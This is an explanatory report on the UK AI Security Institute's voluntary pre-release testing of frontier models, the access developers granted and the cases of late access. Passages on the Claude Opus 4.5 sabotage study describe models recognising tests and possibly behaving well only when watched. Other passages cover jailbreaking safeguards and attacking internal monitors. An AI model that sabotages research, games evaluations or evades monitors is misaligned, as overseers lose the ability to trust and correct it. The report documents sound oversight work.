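# The UK AI Security Institute's record of influencing frontier AI developers without legal powers

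## What is the AI Security Institute, and what can it not compel?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most capable artificial intelligence models, look for ways to make them safer, and tell ministers and allied governments what they learn. Most of the models come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI often tests a model before its developer releases it (pre-deployment testing). No British law requires companies to allow this. They grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so AISI has had no legal force behind any influence it has had on them since 2023.

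### Origins and change of name

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. This was a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, later likened to the launch of Sputnik. At the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the new body's job was to keep sudden advances in AI from taking the country by surprise. It would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers wanted their own testers because most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody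 outside could verify the results.

The early plans covered four kinds of risk. Testers would measure how far a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They would also examine how it might harm society, for instance through biased output or manipulation. They would try to defeat its safeguards, the trained refusals, filters and other measures meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. And they would look for abilities that could put a model beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

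Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. (The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, dates the change a month too early.) Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better suited an institute concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

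People disagreed about how much had changed. *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* (TechRadar) reported Kyle's insistence that the institute's work "won't change". But *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (GovInsider) quoted a government statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and bias had been on the 2023 list. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, saw a turn towards defence and national security, and pointed to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AISI's publications since then support Kyle more than his critics, though not entirely. AISI's list of its work includes studies from 2025 and 2026 on chatbots and voters, persuasion, and models that flatter their users, which are social questions with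 little bearing on weapons. AISI also continued testing frontier models throughout.

### Size, money and place in government

AISI had a little over 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024. AISI says it now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give out in research grants. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, is still its chair, and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser on AI to the Prime Minister, is its director. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), promised a further £120 million in October 2026, as a lump sum rather than yearly funding.

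Official pages differ on which department AISI belongs to. Until the summer of 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government then broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, announced on 22 July in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over responsibility for AISI. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would work from the Cabinet Office too. But AISI's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, and so did the footer of the page where AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

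The Cabinet Office is almost certainly right and the website out of date. In September the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and in October it issued *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the statement in which Narayan told Parliament about AISI's current tests. The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new power over companies.

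### What companies and governments said at Bletchley

AISI's claim to see models before release goes back to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), dated 2 November. It is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what a meeting concluded. Ten governments and the European Union took part, including the United States, Japan, France and the UK. The companies taking part were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

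The participants agreed on the need to rigorously assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. They accepted that developers are responsible for testing their own models, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test them. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where it was safe. The participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the conclusions into practice.

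Those verbs create no legal duty. No company committed to handing over a particular model, or any model by a particular date, and the statement attaches no consequence to a refusal. In Britain, a legal duty of this kind comes from legislation or an enforceable contract, and a chair's summary of a meeting is neither. AISI's later memoranda of understanding with individual companies are not legally binding either.

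The statement has a second weakness. Its passage on outside testing concerns models that companies develop within a government's own country, and most of the companies present were American. Read strictly, the statement therefore gave the US government the leading role in testing most frontier models and left the UK to rely on cooperation with it. The UK government did record that countries where a model is used but not developed remain responsible for protecting their citizens, but that responsibility does not give them a right to inspect a foreign company's unreleased model.

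Public accounts nevertheless described the outcome more firmly. The UK government told the press that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging the safety of frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a heading that eight AI firms had agreed to pre-deployment testing, and by May 2024 AISI itself was referring to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". The government's founding paper for the institute is more cautious. Leading companies had earlier promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, but that promise did not automatically extend to the institute. Ministers had to ask again, and the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access.

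### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model. A developer that declines to provide one, or provides it two days before launch, has broken no law. AISI also cannot delay a release until its staff finish their tests, require a company to fix a weakness they have found, or fine anyone. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in Britain until a regulator, which can refuse, has licensed it, but frontier models need no such licence.

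The UK government chose this deliberately. It wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would take no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. The reasoning was partly scientific. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, and they cannot prove that a safeguard will hold against every attack, so an official certificate of safety would overstate what anyone knows. This is a good argument against certificates but a weaker one against requiring developers to give access, since uncertain tests are still more informative than none.

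Labour came to office promising legislation on the most powerful models but has not yet passed it, and the government still relies on requests. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In a session with MPs that day, he also proposed that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risk, but he put this forward as a principle to "start the conversation" internationally (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI has no legal right to see models, so its access depends on the companies' cooperation. A few weeks before Burnham's remarks, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain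 access" for AISI.

AISI can do some things without anyone's consent. Once a model is on sale, AISI staff can do post-deployment testing, using the model much as any customer could. They need no relationship with the company at all to test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run it. AISI has tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example. It can also brief ministers, and a company may care a good deal about what ministers hear.

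### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on vast amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months of computing and gives the model its general abilities. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Engineers save copies along the way, known as snapshots or checkpoints. They then build the rest of the product around the model, including separate filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. Company staff test the result and decide whether to release it, to whom and with which restrictions. On release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests done on the model. The developer can still tighten the filters, replace the model or withdraw it after release, unless the model is open-weight, in which case other people already have copies.

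An outsider can test a model at several stages, each with a drawback. Testing an early snapshot gives the developer time to act on the findings, but the company will keep training the model, so the released version may behave differently. A near-final version is a better guide to the released product, but by then the launch may be days away. AISI has tested unfinished models, including a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on which it published results in November 2025. Testing after release is the easiest to arrange and the most realistic, but it comes too late to prevent harm in the first days.

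The access AISI needs also depends on the kind of test. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, summarised three of AISI's methods. In red teaming, experts attack a model's safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers assess how far a model would help people who want to do real harm. In agent tests, they give the model tools and a task and see how much it can do by itself. Software can run many agent tests in parallel, but a study with human volunteers takes too long to recruit for and carry out to fit into a short window before launch. The value of the access a company grants therefore depends on how many days testers get and whether they can switch the safeguards off, because when a model refuses to answer, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

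AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that it had carried out several of these tests by October 2024.

### Four steps of influence

A government tester without legal powers can affect a developer to a greater or lesser depth. It helps to separate four steps:

1. AISI gets access to a model.
2. AISI finds something of importance.
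3. The developer changes something, such as a filter or the model's training.
4. The developer alters a release decision: it delays the model, restricts who may use it, or keeps it back.

Each step needs its own evidence, because none follows from the one before. AISI may learn nothing new from a model it is given, and a company may decide not to fix a serious weakness that AISI finds. Evidence of access should show which model AISI received, how long before release, and with which safeguards in place. For a finding, a published result or an account in the system card is enough. A change requires more, ideally the developer's own description of what it altered and a second test in which the old attack fails. Showing that a release was altered requires knowing what the company had planned, and companies seldom publish their plans. A list of models tested cannot prove AISI's claim that its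 close work with developers lets it support their "safety-related decisions", though the claim may well be true.

In 2023, the UK government wrote of developing processes for companies to respond to AISI's results and act where governments saw a risk, but it disclaimed responsibility for whether a model was released. If AISI had never altered a release, it would not have failed at the job it was given, though this would still have shown where the limit of voluntary testing lies.

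Developers might also have made the same changes and release decisions without AISI. They run their own tests, hire other outside testers, and have customers and reputations to protect. Suppose AISI reports a way round a filter and the company closes it within days. If the company's own engineers had already found the same route, AISI's report made little difference. The case for influence is much stronger when AISI found a flaw that nobody else had, the fix addresses that flaw, and the developer credits AISI. Even that credit is not fully reliable, because a company gains from being able to tell customers that a government has examined its model. AISI also gains from reporting success, since its founding paper made its long-term funding conditional on a continued need for it. The public record may also understate AISI's influence, because AISI need not publish everything it tells a developer.

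Release decisions are the hardest to judge. A company may hold a model back because the product is unfinished, it lacks the computing power to serve many users, its own staff are worried, or another government has asked it to. When several of these reasons apply, even people inside the company may not know which one decided the outcome.

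## Which models did it test before release, and on what terms?

AISI, the developers and the press have together named 12 models that AISI tested before or around their release. Anthropic built eight, OpenAI three and Google DeepMind one. The latest in the table is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September 2026. There were probably more, because neither AISI nor the companies publish a complete list.

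| Model and developer | Released | Length of access | What AISI tested | Who published results | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic confirmed the test | Yes |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | "Limited period" | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | AISI, with the US institute (UK biology results withheld) | Yes |
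| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | "Limited period" | Cyber, software and AI development | AISI, with the US institute | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Unknown | Misaligned behaviour | Both | Yes |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | An MP said so; the minister did not confirm it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 8 days | Misaligned behaviour | Both | Yes |
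| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | Unknown | Cyber, misaligned behaviour | Both | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 2026 (AISI's results: 27 April) | Unknown | Misaligned behaviour | AISI | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By 30 April 2026 | Unknown | Cyber | AISI | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Unknown | Cyber | AISI, in an incident report | Probably |
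| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Unknown | Cyber | Anthropic | Almost certainly |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Cyber, misaligned behaviour | AISI | Unclear |

### How firm the entries are

The best documented tests are the two AISI ran in late 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). The institutes published a long technical report on each. Anthropic confirmed the testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI did so in its *o1 system card* (2024). AISI had tested at least one Claude model before that. A June 2024 forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute.

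The evidence for later Claude models comes mostly from Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had given AISI a pre-release snapshot, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so AISI almost certainly ran those tests before the release.

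AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, which Anthropic limited to selected partners because the model was so good at cyberattacks. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic thanked outside testers, including government organisations, but did not say which government body had produced which results. Later that month, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures for how often Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage already under way match those of Anthropic's unnamed tester. AISI published its cyber results on the model separately, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

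The evidence that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 before release is less direct. Anthropic has mentioned AISI's testing of the model without saying when it happened. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model whose pre-release testing excluded AISI. If that is right, AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release.

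The two recent OpenAI entries are weak evidence of early access. AISI published its results on GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026, and Willison (2026) noted the same day that the model was already generally available. AISI may have started testing before the launch, but the publication date is not enough to tell. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) places AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in the same week as the model's release, so it is unclear which came first.

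### An early case: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before releasing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave UK AISI and US AISI access to a version of it. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes "a limited period of access" but doesn't give the number of days. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results.

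Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks. They read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that would make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and simulated environments, ran the full set of tests, and wrote up the findings, fixing a few remaining bugs as they went. Staff therefore spend part of a short testing window getting the tests to work with an unfamiliar model.

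In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far, and the model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to type. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps. AISI's cyber tests were 47 challenges of this kind. Private developers had kept 32 of them unpublished, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. AISI also tried public and private jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards.

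The institutes expected users to get further than testers had in the time allowed, because users would have months to find better prompts and new jailbreaks. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so someone with a bigger budget might have got better results from the model. They could not say whether their findings applied to any version that Anthropic updated after the test. They told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

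Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch, but the public did not see any until 19 November, four weeks after the launch. The biology results published then were only the American institute's because, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI had decided not to publish its own "at this time".

A few weeks later, the same two institutes had trouble testing an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model often failed to use tools or format its output correctly, so staff had to adapt their agent software. They then ran the full set of tests, found that problems remained, made more corrections and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. The early o1 also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. The institutes had tested Claude's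 safeguards but did not test o1's, perhaps because they would have learned little about the finished safeguards from an unfinished set.

### A recent case: Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic gave AISI a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 to test for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals other than those its developers and users intend. AISI chose the tests and had eight days of access, starting on 13 November 2025. No other entry in the table has a published length of access.

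*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes in full how the institute tested whether the model, working as a research assistant inside an AI company, would secretly sabotage AI safety research. The test needed a convincing imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the company's own staff might use it. The researchers built one from the outside by intercepting the messages that the ordinary product sends to Anthropic's servers and copying its tools and the way it manages its work. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the human users and made up the results of the tested model's commands.

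Souly and colleagues varied four features of the scenarios: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Anthropic let them read the full reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. They did not have this access for OpenAI's GPT-5, which they tested in the same study.

The testing had several limitations. The testers took their examples of real use from logs of AISI staff's sessions with Claude Code, which may differ from how Anthropic's researchers work. For one comparison, they used the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. The hardest problem was that the model, when asked, could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. The testers found no sabotage, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

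AISI also did not test the version customers received. Anthropic kept working on the model after the snapshot, and said in the system card that the released version needlessly refused requests somewhat less often and mentioned somewhat more often that it might be being tested. Anthropic had seen no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected AISI's tests to give the same result on the final model. That expectation is plausible, but it rests on Anthropic's own tests.

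Eight days is also too short for some kinds of test. Anthropic ran its own expert red teaming and human uplift trials for biology on an earlier snapshot because these took longer, then used automated tests to check that the released model performed about the same. Participants in one of those trials had four days to complete their task. For the later model Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that one outside assessment of its ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained", which limited the number of experiments.

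### How deep the access went

A tester can have plenty of time with a model and still see little of how it works. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the raw reasoning text, or the ability to train the model further. With white-box access, the tester can examine everything, including the parameters, the training data and the company's design documents. Safeguards are separate from these levels, because a company can switch them off for a tester without revealing the model's inner workings.

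Ordinary use is the shallowest kind of access. A jailbreak that works with this access is a real flaw that any customer could exploit, but a tester learns much less from a refusal. The June 2024 forum post argued that AISI had only this access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its reasons were that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and that the company described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal. This is an argument from silence, but the post also noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testing groups turn down or turn off safety filters, so deeper access was already practical at the time.

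Testing a model with its safeguards off measures how much it could do for someone who had got past them. For these tests, developers can remove the separate filters or provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions in its own biology tests, and says that cyber evaluations normally run without the cyber safeguards of its released models. These tests don't measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, so a tester who wants to judge the risk of a release also needs to test the model with them on.

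Access to a model's reasoning text lets testers compare its stated reasons with its actions. AISI used this access to check whether Mythos Preview described its work honestly to users. AISI's finding of no sabotage is therefore better supported for the Claude models than for GPT-5, where testers saw only actions and answers. The reasoning text is still incomplete evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

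Outsiders who see internal documents can examine the company's argument as well as its model. For example, Anthropic claimed that human researchers were responsible for Mythos Preview's jump in ability, with little help from AI. It admitted that it could not fully substantiate this in public because the details were sensitive, and it gave external reviewers more information. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic also promised some external reviewers the redacted passages and asked them whether the redactions were justified. It did not say whether AISI was one of them.

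AISI has also tried to defeat frontier developers' internal monitors, which ordinary customers cannot test, and it described these attempts in July 2026. None of this amounts to white-box access. For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's own researchers studied the model's internal activity, and AISI examined only the model's behaviour and what it wrote.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have reasons of their own for keeping access short and shallow. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and identified seven security risks in letting outsiders test a model:

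- someone steals the model;
- someone learns enough from its outputs to reconstruct its abilities;
- someone tampers with it;
- a tester's method of defeating the safeguards reaches people who will misuse it;
- a tester exposes confidential material by accident;
- an attacker gets hold of a tester's login details;
- a tester's access continues after the work has ended.

Deeper access makes most of these risks worse. A tester who can only send prompts cannot copy the model's parameters, but one with white-box access might, and so might a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the tester's computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access their task requires, for a limited time. These limits are sensible for security, but they make good testing harder. The institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only a short period to do so, and thought a longer one would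 have produced firmer conclusions.

Google supported the RUSI paper, which considers only private companies and independent researchers as testers, not government regulators. It is therefore better evidence of what worries developers than of how far those worries should apply to AISI. But a government institute is not exempt from them. AISI announced security changes to its evaluations in October 2026 and said that work remained.

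The paper also found no agreed definition of "sufficient" access, so when a company offers eight days with a model snapshot, AISI has no accepted standard for calling the offer inadequate.

### What the agreements promise

AISI has announced arrangements with four of the largest developers. In September 2025 it described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. In December it signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, expanding an existing collaboration. The partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI. AISI's summaries of these arrangements do not mention a minimum number of days for testing, a right to see every new model or a penalty for leaving AISI out. The arrangements guarantee little,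 as Anthropic showed when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI during their collaboration.

The agreements still matter after release. In 2024 the two institutes tied their plans for "more extensive" post-release tests to their agreements with the companies. An account is enough for ordinary use, but testers need the company's help at any stage to switch off safeguards or read the full reasoning text.

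### Who decides what the public learns

AISI and the developers each decide what to publish, and their choices have varied by model. AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI confirmed the test of o1 in its system card but left out the results, which the institutes published 13 days after the release. Anthropic included AISI's conclusions on Opus 4.5 in the system card, along with AISI's warning that it had tested only a limited set of scenarios. Five months later, Anthropic published the results of AISI's tests on Mythos Preview without naming AISI, and readers could tell the tests were AISI's only after AISI published its own post.

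In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and said in the question that Google DeepMind had provided it for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, answering on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. A company's commercial interests can therefore weigh against publication, even when AISI makes the decision.

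The government's refusal to answer kept little secret about Anthropic, which had already named AISI as a tester of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. AISI had also written about the Opus 4.5 snapshot on its own website. An answer would have revealed much more about xAI and Meta, which attended the Bletchley summit but have no model in the table. They may have refused AISI access, or AISI may have tested their models without disclosing it. If the government will not disclose refusals, a company can refuse access without damaging its reputation, and the risk of such damage is one of the few forms of pressure available to an institute without legal powers.

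Outsiders cannot work out what share of frontier models AISI sees before release. Hurel and colleagues, citing AISI's own figures, say the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Only six models in the table date from those years. AISI must have tested the other 24 or so after release, or before release without anyone saying so, and the public record does not show how many fall into each group. The table also favours Anthropic, which has written about outside testing in more detail than its rivals, so the company's eight entries do not prove that it gave AISI more access than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

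## When did companies give access late or not at all?

Two cases of late or missing access between 2023 and August 2026 are well documented. In early 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly gave AISI no models before release, and in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had received it. There is no public evidence showing whether several other developers gave AISI access. They may have refused, AISI may never have asked, or AISI may have run tests that nobody announced.

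### Early 2024

Companies first promised access before the Bletchley summit. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded three chief executives in 2023 to let the government see their latest models before release. That June, he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would grant "early or priority access", according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). This public wording was vaguer, because priority access does not have to come before release.

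In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as chair, Hogarth (2024) wrote on 5 February 2024 that AISI had started pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". He named neither the models nor the companies. In April, Politico published an investigation that seemed to contradict him. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Politico found that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI any time to test it.

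Both accounts can be true if AISI's early tests covered only Google's models. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentions a test of "a frontier model", in the singular, before deployment. This was probably one of Google's Gemini models. The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which relays a Financial Times report from February, says AISI had access to Gemini Ultra before its release. So Hogarth was right that testing had begun, and Politico was right that most of the leading developers were not taking part. But if AISI had tested only one model by May, Hogarth should not have used the plural "companies". The first technical results AISI published, also in May, came from models that were already public.

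It is less clear that the three companies broke a promise. Some readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter suspected that the companies had agreed to nothing beyond Bletchley's vague statement on testing. Another reader pointed out that the companies had not denied making a commitment when Politico asked them. The case is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic because they had also made the June 2023 promise, whereas Meta had only taken part at Bletchley.

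Later in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI access to models before release. If Politico was right that AISI did not test Claude 3 before its release, ITPro was wrong to call Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model released without AISI testing it first.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on standard tests, but published no safety report with it. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that this was because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout and would publish a model card, its usual safety document, at the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

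Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated in May, said a detailed technical report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

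Google took longer still to explain AISI's part. For *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google in April whether AISI or its American counterpart had received Gemini 2.5. A spokesperson described Google's own pre-release tests but did not answer the question, although the company had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini. In August a spokesperson said that Google's models undergo safety checks during development, "including by UK AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Readers could easily have concluded that AISI had tested the model before launch, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after 25 March, and gave no exact date. Google could argue that AISI received the model before its full launch, if it shared it early enough, but the public was already using it by then.

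Google made the August statements in reply to an open letter. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published by the campaign group PauseAI UK on 29 August, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the list has since grown to 63. Only 14 are MPs, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say for each model which government bodies and other outsiders had tested it and when.

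A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was meeting its public commitments. The company also said it stood by its testing and reporting, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google partly met the letter's last request by naming three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

PauseAI's accusation against Google was fair about disclosure but weaker about access. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* cites two promises that companies made in Seoul. One was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran its own tests before release, and this promise did not oblige it to show AISI the model first. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that promise. The other was to explain how governments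 were involved, "if at all", in assessing risks. Google did not do this for five months, even when reporters asked directly. The commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, but the date on which AISI received a model already in public use seems unlikely to do either.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

Meta came closest to an open refusal. When Politico asked about pre-deployment testing in 2024, Meta's spokesperson argued that it was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations. That explains why Meta might turn AISI down, but no published evidence shows that Meta refused an AISI request for a particular model. In January 2026, Narayan would not say whether Meta or xAI had given AISI early access to their latest models.

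Answers to two further parliamentary questions about xAI's chatbot Grok revealed little more. One MP asked whether AISI had assessed Grok before launch. In *Grok*, Narayan (2026) replied on 10 February that AISI regularly tests models "across leading labs" and works with them to improve safeguards when it finds weaknesses, but he did not say whether xAI was one of those labs. Another MP asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok. In his answer of 5 March, Narayan (2026) neither confirmed nor denied that AISI had assessed it.

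xAI has since agreed to government testing in the United States. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists it with Google and Microsoft among the companies that signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* says that all three would give their models to both CAISI and AISI. For xAI this is probably a mistake. Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes, and Google already had an arrangement with AISI, but AISI has announced nothing with xAI. The American agreement shows that xAI does not object to government testers in general. It leaves open whether xAI refused AISI or AISI never asked.

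There is no sign that Microsoft refused AISI anything. The company's president, Brad Smith, publicly backed the institute when it was founded. In AISI's early years, Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models rather than frontier models of its own, so AISI may have had little reason to ask it for access before the two signed their partnership in May 2026.

AISI probably never asked Chinese developers for early access. No Chinese company took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing, and neither AISI nor any Chinese developer has mentioned such a request. AISI has instead tested Chinese open-weight models after release, including Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with CAISI. Early access would be especially valuable for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release.

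### How good were the companies' reasons?

Companies worried that testing would slow their releases. According to The Verge, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. These were reasonable questions to ask a new institute with 23 technical researchers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". But about two months after that remark, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI had tested beforehand.

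Companies also don't have to wait for AISI's results, because AISI cannot delay a release. Google could have let AISI test Gemini 2.5 Pro while its own staff were testing it. Around the launch, Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap", so haste may explain the late handover, though Google did not say so. Haste is a weaker excuse for giving AISI no time before release than for giving it only a few days.

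Politico's sources at the companies also feared that testers might leak trade secrets. That risk grows with deeper access, but Anthropic and OpenAI later let AISI do more than send prompts, and in September 2025 it thanked them for "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Reportedly, neither had given it even an unreleased model in early 2024, so they must have come to think the risk was manageable. Security is also a weak explanation for the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, because Google was about to let the public send prompts to the model.

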